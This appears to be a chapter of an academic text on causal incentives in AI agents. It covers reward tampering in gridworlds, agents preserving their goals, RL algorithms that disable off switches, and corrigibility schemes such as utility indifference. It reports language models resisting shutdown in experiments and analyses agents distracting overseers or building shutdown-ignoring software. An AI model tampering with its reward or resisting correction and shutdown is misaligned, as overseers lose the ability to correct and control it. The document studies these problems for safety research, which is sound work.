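The example is a mouse on ice that can choose to go left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse had time to learn this, it would choose left. It would also choose left if the ice made it slip three times in four. Its decision rule therefore responds to the mechanisms for both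 the cheese and the ice.

A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from the means to it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position matters only as a means. In the model, getting the cheese has no later effects to remove, and the mouse still adapts to changes in what determines whether it gets the cheese. The procedure therefore labels getting the cheese as utility. It labels the mouse's movement as a decision because the rule governing the movement responds to that utility, and would stop responding if the movement had no effects.

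Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions. Agents must choose optimally after every change and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to set mechanisms freely. No two agents can share a utility. If a person and a robot assistant do, for instance, the procedure wrongly treats them as one agent.

The assumptions also rule out agents that influence others through their own decision rules. Suppose we add an action 2 to the actor-critic system that always leads to the bad state. A critic that foresaw the actor's response could give actions 0 and 1 an estimate of −1, and action 2 an estimate of 0. The actor would then take action 2, and the critic's prediction would be right every time. If the critic instead gave accurate estimates for all three actions, its average squared error would be 0.16. Kenton and colleagues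 leave open which systems would learn to exploit such influence.

In their analysis, the single-decision test is reliable only if no mechanism except a decision rule responds to other mechanisms. This condition explains why the two diagrams of the Q-learner disagree. When the reward is the utility, swapping the effects of the actions does not change how the reward depends on the state, and only the decision rule adapts. When the estimate is the utility, the swap also changes the table, which determines how utility depends on the action. The condition then fails, so the missing path does not show that training gives the learner no reason to influence the state.

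Leaving the critic out of the actor-critic diagram avoids the problem. When the diagram contains only the action, state and reward, the actor's rule responds directly to how its actions affect the state, and the test detects an incentive on both the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard this smaller diagram as an accurate but less detailed description of the same system.

### Which variables to include

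Leaving out the critic changes which node counts as utility, and leaving out other variables can have similar effects. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines the thermometer, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because it would have been different if people measured temperature on another scale. If we leave out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the designer's utility.

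Both descriptions are reasonable, but the thermometer's status depends on what else we include. In an online comment, Kenton said he expected that merging variables into coarser ones would usually preserve the presence of at least one agent, though not the number of agents. He had no results on this.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also question the division into variables and mechanisms, noting that Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes something a mechanism. When they redraw the mouse example with the same causal structure but mark no variables as mechanisms, the procedure no longer finds an agent.

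Their alternative measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility than by assuming that all actions are equally likely. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and one that does so with probability 0.8 scores 0.19. The measure needs no separate mechanisms, but it does not settle whether to describe the Q-learner as pursuing the reward or the estimate. Always taking action 1 is the unique best policy for both, so the trained learner scores 0.69 for each.

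If we swap the effects of the actions after training, the learner still scores 0.69 for the reward, even though it now takes the worse action every time. This is because, under the measure, consistently minimizing a utility is just as goal-directed as maximizing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such behaviour a negative score. They also acknowledge that their measure may not carry over to changed environments and suggest applying it to behaviour after interventions.

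Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the dependence is unavoidable. In their view, whether something is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, which causal variables we use, what we accept as a goal and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They cite Nan Jiang's example of a neural-network learner whose boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. We could likewise put the Q-learner's table inside or outside the agent.

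Abel and colleagues suggest judging such descriptions by their power to predict or explain, though they do not settle how to choose between them. By that standard, the better diagram of the Q-learner depends on what we want to predict. The estimate diagram correctly predicts that a learner with a fixed table will keep taking action 1 after a swap, and the reward diagram correctly predicts that retraining will lead it to take action 0.

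### When two parts make one agent

Kenton and colleagues presented the diagram without a critic as accurate but did not prove that it was. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) prove that it is. They call a simpler model a valid abstraction of a detailed one if corresponding changes to the two models always lead to the same results.

Let $s_a$ be the probability that action a leads to the good state, and let $r_g$ and $r_b$ be the expected rewards in the good and bad states. The critic's estimate for action a is

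$$s_a r_g + (1 - s_a) r_b,$$

and the actor takes the action with the higher estimate. A single agent that maximized expected reward would compare the same two numbers. The two models therefore predict the same action for any values of these probabilities and rewards, including those after a swap. This justifies analysing the pair as one agent with an incentive to control the state.

The proof assumes that the critic learns both estimates correctly, but this is not guaranteed even if each part does its best given the other. Suppose the critic's estimates are 0.2 for action 0 and 0.1 for action 1. The actor takes action 0, for which the estimate is correct, so the critic cannot improve its score while the actor's rule stays the same. The actor cannot improve its own score by switching either. The average reward remains 0.2, although a single reward-maximizing agent would get 0.8. If the actor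 sometimes tries action 1, the error lowers the critic's score, and training can correct the estimate.

The abstraction also covers only changes the critic can adapt to. If we freeze the table and then swap the effects of the actions, the actor keeps taking action 1, but the single-agent model predicts action 0. The single-agent model also has no variable to represent a direct overwrite of the table.

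Even when two agents share a utility, treating them as a single agent can lead to wrong predictions. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If both choose 0, neither can gain by switching alone, as with the two wrong digits on the lock. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both.

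Jørgensen and colleagues also give conditions under which grouping parts cannot create a new agent. If none of the parts adapts to anything, and the simpler model keeps all the distinctions in what the group observes, then the group does not adapt either. Grouping a fixed table with a fixed rule for reading it therefore does not create an adaptive agent when the simpler model keeps those distinctions.

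## A reward function that can change between decisions

The two diagrams of the Q-learner labeled different nodes as the utility, but the reward function never changed. Some systems can receive a new reward function while they are running. For example, a manufacturer might send a household robot an update that rewards it for tidy rooms instead of empty bins. If the robot can avoid the update, its choice at one step affects which goal it pursues at the next.

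### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a gridworld, a simple game on a board of squares. The agent moves from square to square and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its reward at each step depends on what is in a goal area:

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

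Each parameter θ is either +1 or −1. Each has its own square on the board, and its sign flips when the agent steps on that square. When the agent visits another square, where a user stands, the user sets the diamond parameter to +1 and the rock parameter to −1, because the intended task is to gather diamonds. At the start of the game, the parameters reward rocks instead.

The designers rely on the agent visiting the user to correct this error. They assume that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the parameter squares. If it does either, it is tampering with its reward function. As with the Q-learner, whether this counts as tampering depends on labels. If the parameter squares were labeled as an ordinary feature of the board, stepping on them would be a good move.

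A constructed version with two decisions makes it easier to compare different designs. The current reward function gives 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. At the first decision, the agent chooses one of three routes:

- The direct route costs nothing and passes the user, who reverses both values.
- A detour costs 0.2 and leaves the function unchanged.
- A tampering route also costs 0.2 and makes rocks and diamonds both worth 1.

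At the second decision, the agent gathers a rock, a diamond or both, whichever is best under the function then in force.

### An agent that maximizes the rewards it receives

A standard reinforcement learning agent evaluates each later step by the reward function in effect at that step. In the diagram, a path runs from the first action through the next reward function directly to the next reward. The agent can therefore get more reward by changing the function, even if nothing else changes.

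On the direct route, the agent later gathers a diamond for a reward of 1. The detour leads to a rock and a total of 0.8. After tampering, the agent gathers both objects for a reward of 2, or 1.8 after the penalty for the route. It therefore tampers, and would do so for any penalty below 1. In the gridworld, the optimal standard agent also sets both parameters to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds. It would have no reason to tamper only if its reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state.

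### Judging the future by the present function

Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem when he designed Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was for the agent to evaluate its plans with the reward function it has now. An agent choosing at step k then maximizes the first of these sums instead of the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

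Here $S_t$ is the state at step t and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at that step. When the agent chooses at step k, $\Theta_k$ is already in place, so the agent cannot change it. Changing a later function no longer changes the score the agent gives to a later state, so the direct path to reward disappears.

But at the next step, the agent will plan with whatever reward function it has then. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. An agent that reverses its own earlier plans in this way is called time-inconsistent. This agent does so because its reward function changed, whereas the farmer who planned to harvest left the field idle because the effort was now immediate.

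An agent can either foresee this change of plan or ignore it. A foreseeing agent predicts that its later self will act on the later reward function, but judges the results by the present one. If it takes the direct route, its later self will gather a diamond, worth −1 under the present function. If it tampers, its later self will gather both objects, for a total of 1 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.2. If it takes the detour, its later self will gather a rock, for a total of 0.8, so it chooses this option. In the gridworld, the optimal foreseeing agent avoids both the user and the parameter squares and gathers rocks.

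The incentive now runs along a longer path:

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R_3.$$

The first action affects the later reward function, which affects the later action and so the final state. The reward for that state comes from the first function. If the agent took the detour but the function changed as it would have on the direct route, utility would fall from 0.8 to −1.2. The agent would take the detour as long as it reduced utility by less than 1.2, since the next-best option, tampering, is worth −0.2. With a reduction of 0.2, even a small risk of correction justifies the detour. If the user reverses the values with probability *p*, the direct route is worth 1 − 2*p*, so the detour is better whenever *p* exceeds 0.1.

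This incentive depends on the rule at the second decision. If the later self gathered rocks regardless of which reward function was in force, changing the function would not affect the outcome. The foreseeing agent could then take the direct route and expect a utility of 1.

An ignoring agent plans as though it will control all its later actions and choose them by its present reward function. This idea comes from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. The diagram of the agent's objective has no path from the later reward function to reward, so the agent has no incentive to control that function. The agent is less short-sighted than an LCDT agent because it still plans its later actions and ignores only the possibility that a different function will guide them.

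The ignoring agent expects to gather a rock whichever route it takes, so it chooses the direct route, which carries no penalty. The user then reverses the values, and the agent's later self gathers a diamond. In the gridworld, the optimal ignoring agent likewise does not avoid the user or change the parameters itself, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

| Agent | Direct route | Detour | Tampering route | What it gathers |
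|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.8 | **1.8** | both |
| Foreseeing | −1 | **0.8** | −0.2 | rock |
| Ignoring | **1** | 0.8 | 0.8 | diamond |

The figures are what each agent expects from each route, with its choice in bold. The ignoring agent does not seek correction. If a route around the user carried a slightly smaller penalty, it would take that route and gather a rock. If the tampering route carried no penalty, the agent would be indifferent between tampering and passing the user. The foreseeing agent would protect its reward function from accidental tampering, but it also protects the function from the user. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the choice between the two designs depends on whether protection against accidents matters more than the user's ability to make changes.

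### The argument that agents preserve their goals

The foreseeing agent behaves as Omohundro (2007) predicted in *The Basic AI Drives*, which argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would act against its original goal, so while it still loves books, it has a reason to prevent the change.

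Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have a drive to preserve their goals, because a new goal would change their later choices. This incentive runs through a later decision, so an agent that ignores the effect of a new goal on that decision lacks the drive, however capable it is.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove results for three similar designs. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. It can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum, by typing a command instead of a move.

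The first design, called hedonistic, scores each future step with the utility function the program will have by then. With a discount factor of 0.9, the replacement guarantees a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the most any policy can achieve. The program therefore has an incentive to make the change, after which winning at chess no longer affects its score. The second design scores the future with its present function but ignores how the change would affect its later moves. It gives the same score to making the change and leaving the function alone, so it might damage itself by accident.

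The third design, called realistic, corresponds to the foreseeing agent. Suppose it considers adopting a new policy that would, after some possible observation, choose an action that is worse according to the original utility function. Every observation has positive probability under the model, so adopting this policy would lower the agent's expected utility, and an optimal agent never does it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

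Bill Hibbard proved an earlier version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases its expected utility. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that his proof shows only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of the second design. Their theorem covers every optimal policy. The difference is similar to that between E-optimal and A-optimal incentives, and it matters for safety because a designer may not know how an agent will choose between equally good options.

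The theorem does not guarantee that the original goal is good. A realistic agent with the wrong utility function will resist correction. If its designers intended the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent may modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility.

A foreseeing agent does not always keep its goals intact, either. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that would resist a change making it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But a system facing a worse alternative might accept a change that preserved part of its goal. In the two-step example, if someone blocked the detour, the foreseeing agent would tamper, because it values a later self that gathers both objects at −0.2 and one that gathers only a diamond at −1.

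Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it does not. They say an agent does not fail to take the means to its ends by abandoning a goal, because the goal is then no longer one of its ends. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving desires, even when the desires are random.

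The timing objection concerns what counts as a failure of rationality. It does not alter the foreseeing agent's calculation, because the agent makes that calculation before the change, while it still values rocks. An agent that maximizes expected utility by its present function will take the detour, whether or not rationality requires it to maximize that way.

### Three assumptions

The analysis of foreseeing and ignoring agents in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* depends on three assumptions about the reward function:

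- **Private:** the function affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- **Uninformative:** the function reveals nothing about how the world will respond to those actions.
- **State-based:** the reward for a later step depends on the state of the world at that step, not on which reward function is in force.

If all three assumptions hold, an agent that foresees changes to its reward function has no reason to influence a later one except to preserve its current goal. For an agent that ignores such changes, the first and third assumptions are enough to remove any incentive to influence the reward function.

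The function is no longer private if others can read it. Suppose a trader gives a free rock to any agent that values both rocks and diamonds. The ignoring agent now expects two rocks if it tampers, for a total of 1.8, so it no longer takes the direct route. An agent might similarly change its function to convince others that it will cooperate. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a more hostile example. An agent could add to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and reveal that desire to deter attacks.

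If the reward function is informative, a foreseeing agent may change it as an experiment, because the user's reaction could reveal something useful about the world. The ignoring agent avoids this problem if it also assumes that its later selves won't observe the later reward functions.

The third assumption fails if the present function refers to later functions. Omohundro's extreme case is an agent whose utility is how long its stored utility function equals zero, so it does best by overwriting that function with zero. He also mentions an agent that deletes parts of a very large utility function to save memory. This case violates the privacy assumption, because the stored function takes up resources the agent could use elsewhere.

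### Learning what the user intended

The foreseeing agent resists correction, and the ignoring agent doesn't plan for it. The same paper describes two other designs that can anticipate a correction without trying to prevent it.

In direct learning, utility depends on the intended reward function, which the agent does not know but can learn about from the user's instructions. The agent can influence this evidence, but the evidence affects reward only through the agent's later actions. Under assumptions like those above, the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative, as with the forgetful agent's note.

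Suppose a direct learner starts the two-step problem thinking the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. If it visits the user, it learns which one to gather and expects a utility of 1. On either of the other routes, it has to guess and expects −0.2. It therefore visits the user, and unlike the ignoring agent, it would give up some utility to do so. If it were already 90% sure that the user wanted diamonds, guessing would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 before any travel penalty, so the visit would still add 0.2. In the gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible.

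This design's weakness is that the agent never observes the intended rewards, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's instructions relate to them. The designer has to specify that relationship in advance. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. An incentive to gather information can also be harmful, for example if it leads the agent to forcefully interrogate the user.

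In the other design, the agent maximizes a counterfactual reward function, which is the one it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the gridworld, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds even if it never visits the user. The route it actually takes does not affect what would have happened under the safe policy, so it cannot gain by tampering.

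This avoids having to specify how instructions relate to intentions, as long as the agent can learn how the user responds. But the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, the user might change the reward function only after seeing the agent's actual behaviour cause damage. For such cases, the paper suggests making the agent ignore possible changes to its learning process, so that the user could replace that process without resistance.

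Even a secure reward function can receive false information. In a second gridworld, the agent can add fake diamonds to its camera image, and the reward function counts them as real. Hibbard proposed basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. But these beliefs come from a predictive model, which can also change between decisions. An agent that foresees such changes may have an incentive to preserve its model, for the same reason it preserves its reward function.

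### Which learning algorithms foresee a change

These designs describe what an agent maximizes, but it isn't obvious which of them a given learning algorithm will resemble. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested a related question in environments where the action taken may differ from the one the agent chose, for instance because a supervisor intervened. An agent can either take future interventions into account or plan as if there will be none.

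They compared four algorithms, starting with Q-learning, which updates its estimates using the next action it currently rates highest. Sarsa is similar but uses a next action that follows the current policy. Which action that means is ambiguous when someone changes the agent's action, so they tested two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and compares their total rewards.

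The main tests used two gridworlds that Jan Leike and colleagues designed. In one, the agent may be stopped on its way to a goal unless it first presses a button that disables its off switch. In the other, it can pick up a small reward by drinking whisky, after which a random action replaces its chosen one 90% of the time. Langlois and Everitt made this grid smaller and biased the random actions away from the goal, so that being drunk remained a disadvantage.

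| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

An example with invented numbers shows why the algorithms differ. Suppose the whisky gives a reward of 1. At the next step, the agent's chosen action is worth 10, but 90% of the time it is replaced by a random action worth 4 on average. Q-learning values drinking at 1 + 10 = 11. Empirical Sarsa values it at 1 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6. Staying sober is worth 10, so only the Q-learner drinks.

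Leike and colleagues had found the same difference between Q-learning and Sarsa, and suggested that it arose because Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction does not predict the result, since Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. They prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both converge to the values that would be correct if nobody changed the actions, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state during training. Virtual Sarsa was less stable in the off-switch task, where individual runs sometimes moved between strategies.

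Empirical Sarsa accounts for interventions at later steps, but not at the present one. The evolution strategy accounts for both, and in a third environment it was the only algorithm to find the policy with the highest reward.

None of the four algorithms both left the off switch alone and avoided the whisky. This is the same trade-off as the one between the ignoring and foreseeing agents, since an algorithm that ignores interventions ignores both helpful and harmful ones. A designer can sometimes avoid this trade-off by choosing what the algorithm records. If Q-learning records the action the agent chose instead of the one carried out, it treats the effects of whisky as part of the environment and learns to avoid them. This works only if the intervention depends on the choice at that step and not on the rest of the policy.

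The experiments changed actions, not reward functions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* connects the two by suggesting that some forms of Sarsa may naturally act like foreseeing agents and Q-learning like an ignoring one. But the comparison applies only if the algorithm also evaluates later states with its present reward function. A Q-learner that just learns from the rewards it receives is still a standard agent, so it has a standard agent's incentive to tamper.

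### Screening experience before learning from it

A newer experiment confirms that such a learner tampers. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses a variant of rocks and diamonds in which each diamond in the goal area gives a reward of 1 per step and each rock gives −1. A switch changes the reward for rocks to 10, but the intended task is still to gather diamonds. Q-learning with a neural network learned to exploit the switch.

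Their own method treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent. If a reward differs from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. In the gridworlds, each copy received 5,000 updates. The program then scores both copies' policies with the agent's present reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it would lead to a lower score. Like the foreseeing agent, the method predicts how a later self would behave and evaluates that behaviour by present standards.

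Over ten runs, the method performed about as well as an agent trained directly on the intended rewards, but it had to look far enough ahead. In another gridworld, comparing the agent before and after a single update did not reliably prevent it from exploiting a false reward, because one update hardly changes behaviour. By the time behaviour does change, the agent already estimates that the exploit is better.

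A simpler approach worked equally well in rocks and diamonds. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after initial training and let the agent learn from every new experience, using the frozen model's rewards instead of the observed ones. This agent matched the one trained on the intended rewards in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. The benefit in rocks and diamonds therefore came from judging outcomes by an earlier reward function, and there is no evidence that screening added anything. Screening did help in a task where the agent could take a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor was present, because performance collapsed with the frozen model alone.

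Both approaches first trained the agent in a copy of the grid without the switch, where it learned to value diamonds. The original gridworld instead starts with a function that rewards rocks. An agent trained on that function would give any diamond-gathering policy a low score, so the screening would probably reject the user's correction. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences.

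## A shutdown button between two decisions

A user who can correct an agent's reward function can often also switch the agent off. An agent that cares about later rewards may try to prevent the shutdown, just as the foreseeing agent took a detour to preserve its goal. Whether it has a reason to prevent shutdown depends on how it will respond when someone asks it to stop.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model the problem with two decisions. At the first, the agent may influence a human overseer. The human then asks it to shut down or lets it continue, and at the second decision the agent obeys or refuses. The diagram contains the path

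$$D_1 \rightarrow H \rightarrow D_2 \rightarrow S \rightarrow U,$$

where H is the human's instruction and S is whether the agent has shut down. S is separate from the second decision because the agent's choice doesn't always settle the matter. Other programs that it started may keep running, or the human may simply pull the plug.

Their example is a future chatbot whose training rewards it for long conversations. It can steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask to stop, and it can open a new chat window if the user asks anyway.

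### Why an obedient agent might interfere

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it stops. If the agent leaves the human alone, the human presses a shutdown button with probability 0.5. The agent can instead distract the human, which reduces its reward by 1, and the human then never presses the button.

If the agent has to obey at the second decision, leaving the human alone gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and distraction gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent distracts the human. If the instruction alone responded as though the agent had left the human alone, the agent would still lose 1 for the distraction and would have to stop half the time, for an expected utility of 4. The first decision therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the instruction.

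If the agent can ignore the button, it leaves the human alone and keeps running, which gives it a utility of 10. The instruction no longer affects utility, so the incentive disappears.

| Rule at the second decision | Leave the human alone | Distract the human | Best option, if only the instruction changed | Incentive on the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 5 | **9** | 4 | yes |
| Ignore | **10** | 9 | 10 | no |

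When the agent can choose both decision rules, every optimal policy ignores the button, so the incentive to control the button is only E-pre-optimal. If a designer forces the agent to obey the button, the incentive is present under every optimal policy. The agent has a reason to interfere with the button at the first decision because it will obey the button at the second. An agent that ignores the button has no such reason, but pressing the button won't stop it.

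Partial obedience is enough to create the incentive. If the agent obeys a press with probability *q*, its expected utility from leaving the human alone is 10 − 5*q*. The instruction affects expected utility by 5*q*, but distracting the human is better than leaving them alone only if *q* exceeds 0.2.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a guard who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the slightest hint of defection. The system can still defect if it first takes control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong expects this to add only slight difficulty for a superintelligent system.

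*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a general theorem about such cases that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024. The agent can prevent the button from being pressed, leave it alone or press it. It reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and it presses the button itself if its preference is the reverse. The theorem assumes that the agent plans backwards from its later choices and cares about tampering only for its consequences.

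### A request as evidence

In our example, a press gives the agent no information about whether running is a good idea. Thorstad argues that a real request would often be a credible warning, and that an agent might change its mind after hearing it. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the things it finds on a walk than leave them, but drops them when he asks.

Suppose running is worth 10 when the human would let the agent continue, and −5 when the human would press the button. If the agent leaves the human alone and obeys, it gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it distracts the human, it runs in both cases and gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) − 1 = 1.5, so it now has a reason to leave the human alone. There is still an instrumental control incentive on the instruction, because the agent's utility would fall from 5 to 2.5 if the human never pressed the button. But the instruction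 benefits the agent by giving it information, as the forgetful agent's note does.

This is the idea behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn. Carey and Everitt point out that such an agent may ignore instructions if its initial beliefs are wrong or if the human gives poor instructions. Thorstad's reply to the theorem therefore depends on the agent's beliefs and values. He accepts this, but says that anyone who uses the theorem to predict a catastrophe also has to defend assumptions about them.

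Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 resisted the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling them to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in the three models it tested by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that the shutdown served any other purpose.

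### Paying the agent to stop

A designer can change the utility an agent gets from stopping instead of relying on the agent to learn from a request. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) combines two utility functions. If nobody presses the button, the agent's normal utility applies. If somebody does, a shutdown utility that rewards stopping applies.

Whether the agent interferes depends on the size of the reward for stopping. Suppose that after the button is pressed, the agent gets *c* for stopping and 0 for continuing. Leaving the human alone is then worth 5 + *c*/2, so the agent still prefers to distract the human, which is worth 9, if *c* is below 8. If it can also press the button itself and loses 1 by doing so, it presses when *c* is above 12 and does neither when *c* is between 8 and 12. If it loses only 0.1 by interfering in either way, this safe range shrinks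 to between 9.8 and 10.2. Soares and colleagues warn that too high a reward could be dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose to make people press it.

At exactly 10, the agent leaves the human alone and obeys. It gets 10 whether or not the human presses the button, so the instruction affects its behaviour but not its utility. The agent therefore no longer has an incentive to control the instruction, and distracting the human would only lower its utility by 1.

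A fixed reward of 10 works only while running is worth 10. An agent that unexpectedly won a lottery, for instance, would have more to lose from a shutdown. Utility indifference, a method that Armstrong proposed, therefore adjusts the reward to the agent's first action *a*. After a press, the agent receives its shutdown utility $U_S$ plus a correction based on its normal utility $U_N$:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

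The agent then expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it chooses its first action exactly as a normal agent would if that agent believed nobody would press the button. If somebody does press it, the agent maximizes its shutdown utility.

### A loose wire and a coin

Such an agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it notices a loose wire behind the button that it could repair. Repairing the wire would lower the agent's utility from 10 to 9.99, so it leaves the wire loose.

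A similar problem arises when the agent creates other systems. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that writing software that responds to the shutdown button, rather than software that ignores it, lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and that the shutdown utility includes a penalty of 1,000 if the machinery keeps running after a press. If the agent writes the software that ignores the button, the correction rises to 1,010 and cancels the penalty. The agent still expects 10, so it chooses that software. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the difference in utility and however large the penalty.

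The correction can even give the agent a reason to press the button. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent's normal utility is 10 or 0. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin shows tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so normal utility without a press is always 10. The correction gives the agent that same 10 after tails, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", a criticism that the philosopher David Lewis made of evidential decision theory, which rates actions by what they are evidence for.

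In this case the instrumental control incentive comes back. If the agent built the arm but nobody pressed the button, its utility would fall from 10 to 5. Matching the average utilities with and without a press removes the incentive in the earlier example because a press there gives no information about how well the task would have gone.

### Causal indifference

Causal indifference changes how the agent imagines the instruction. The agent evaluates each policy in two imagined worlds, one in which an outside intervention sets the instruction to "continue" and one in which it sets it to "stop", and adds the results:

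$$\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid do(H = \text{continue})] + \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid do(H = \text{stop})].$$

The agent's first action cannot change either instruction, so this objective excludes the causal path from the action to the instruction. But it still depends on the action's other effects, including whether the agent will be able to stop.

On the building site, the cheaper software is worth 10 in the "continue" world and −1,000 in the "stop" world. The responsive software is worth 9.99 and 0 respectively, so the agent writes the responsive software. The agent repairs the loose wire for the same reason, as long as the shutdown utility penalizes failing to stop. The arm also no longer benefits the agent, because intervening on the button leaves the coin fair and the agent's normal utility at 5.

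The drawback of this method is that the agent plans for strange worlds. If something other than a human decision sets the button, the button no longer has its usual connection to what people want. In the "continue" world, people may be trying to press a button that won't go down. Jessica Taylor examines this problem in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). She considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but finds this solution brittle and unrealistic.

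Neither form of indifference guarantees that the human will know when to press the button. Suppose distracting the human gives the agent 1 instead of taking away 1. Both kinds of indifferent agent then distract the human to gain the extra 1. They have no incentive to control the instruction, but they change it as a side effect. Carey and Everitt give a similar counterexample in which the human's expected utility is −1/4 under either method, although shutting the agent down would have given 0.

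### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt therefore also state conditions on the agent's behaviour that apply whatever its objective. They judge the outcome by the human's utility, where 0 is neutral.

- **Obedience:** if the human asks for a shutdown, the agent and any systems it has created always shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they would be better off on average with one.
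- **Caution:** if the agent shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least 0.

If all three conditions hold, the human's expected utility is at least 0. The proof divides what the human might observe before giving an instruction into two cases. If a shutdown would be better, a vigilant human asks for one and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the utility of a shutdown. Otherwise, the human does at least as well as with a shutdown. Averaged over all observations, the human's utility is therefore at least as high as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that this average would be at least 0.

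Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for example by running an electricity network that would fail without it. A vigilant human would then have no reason to press the button.

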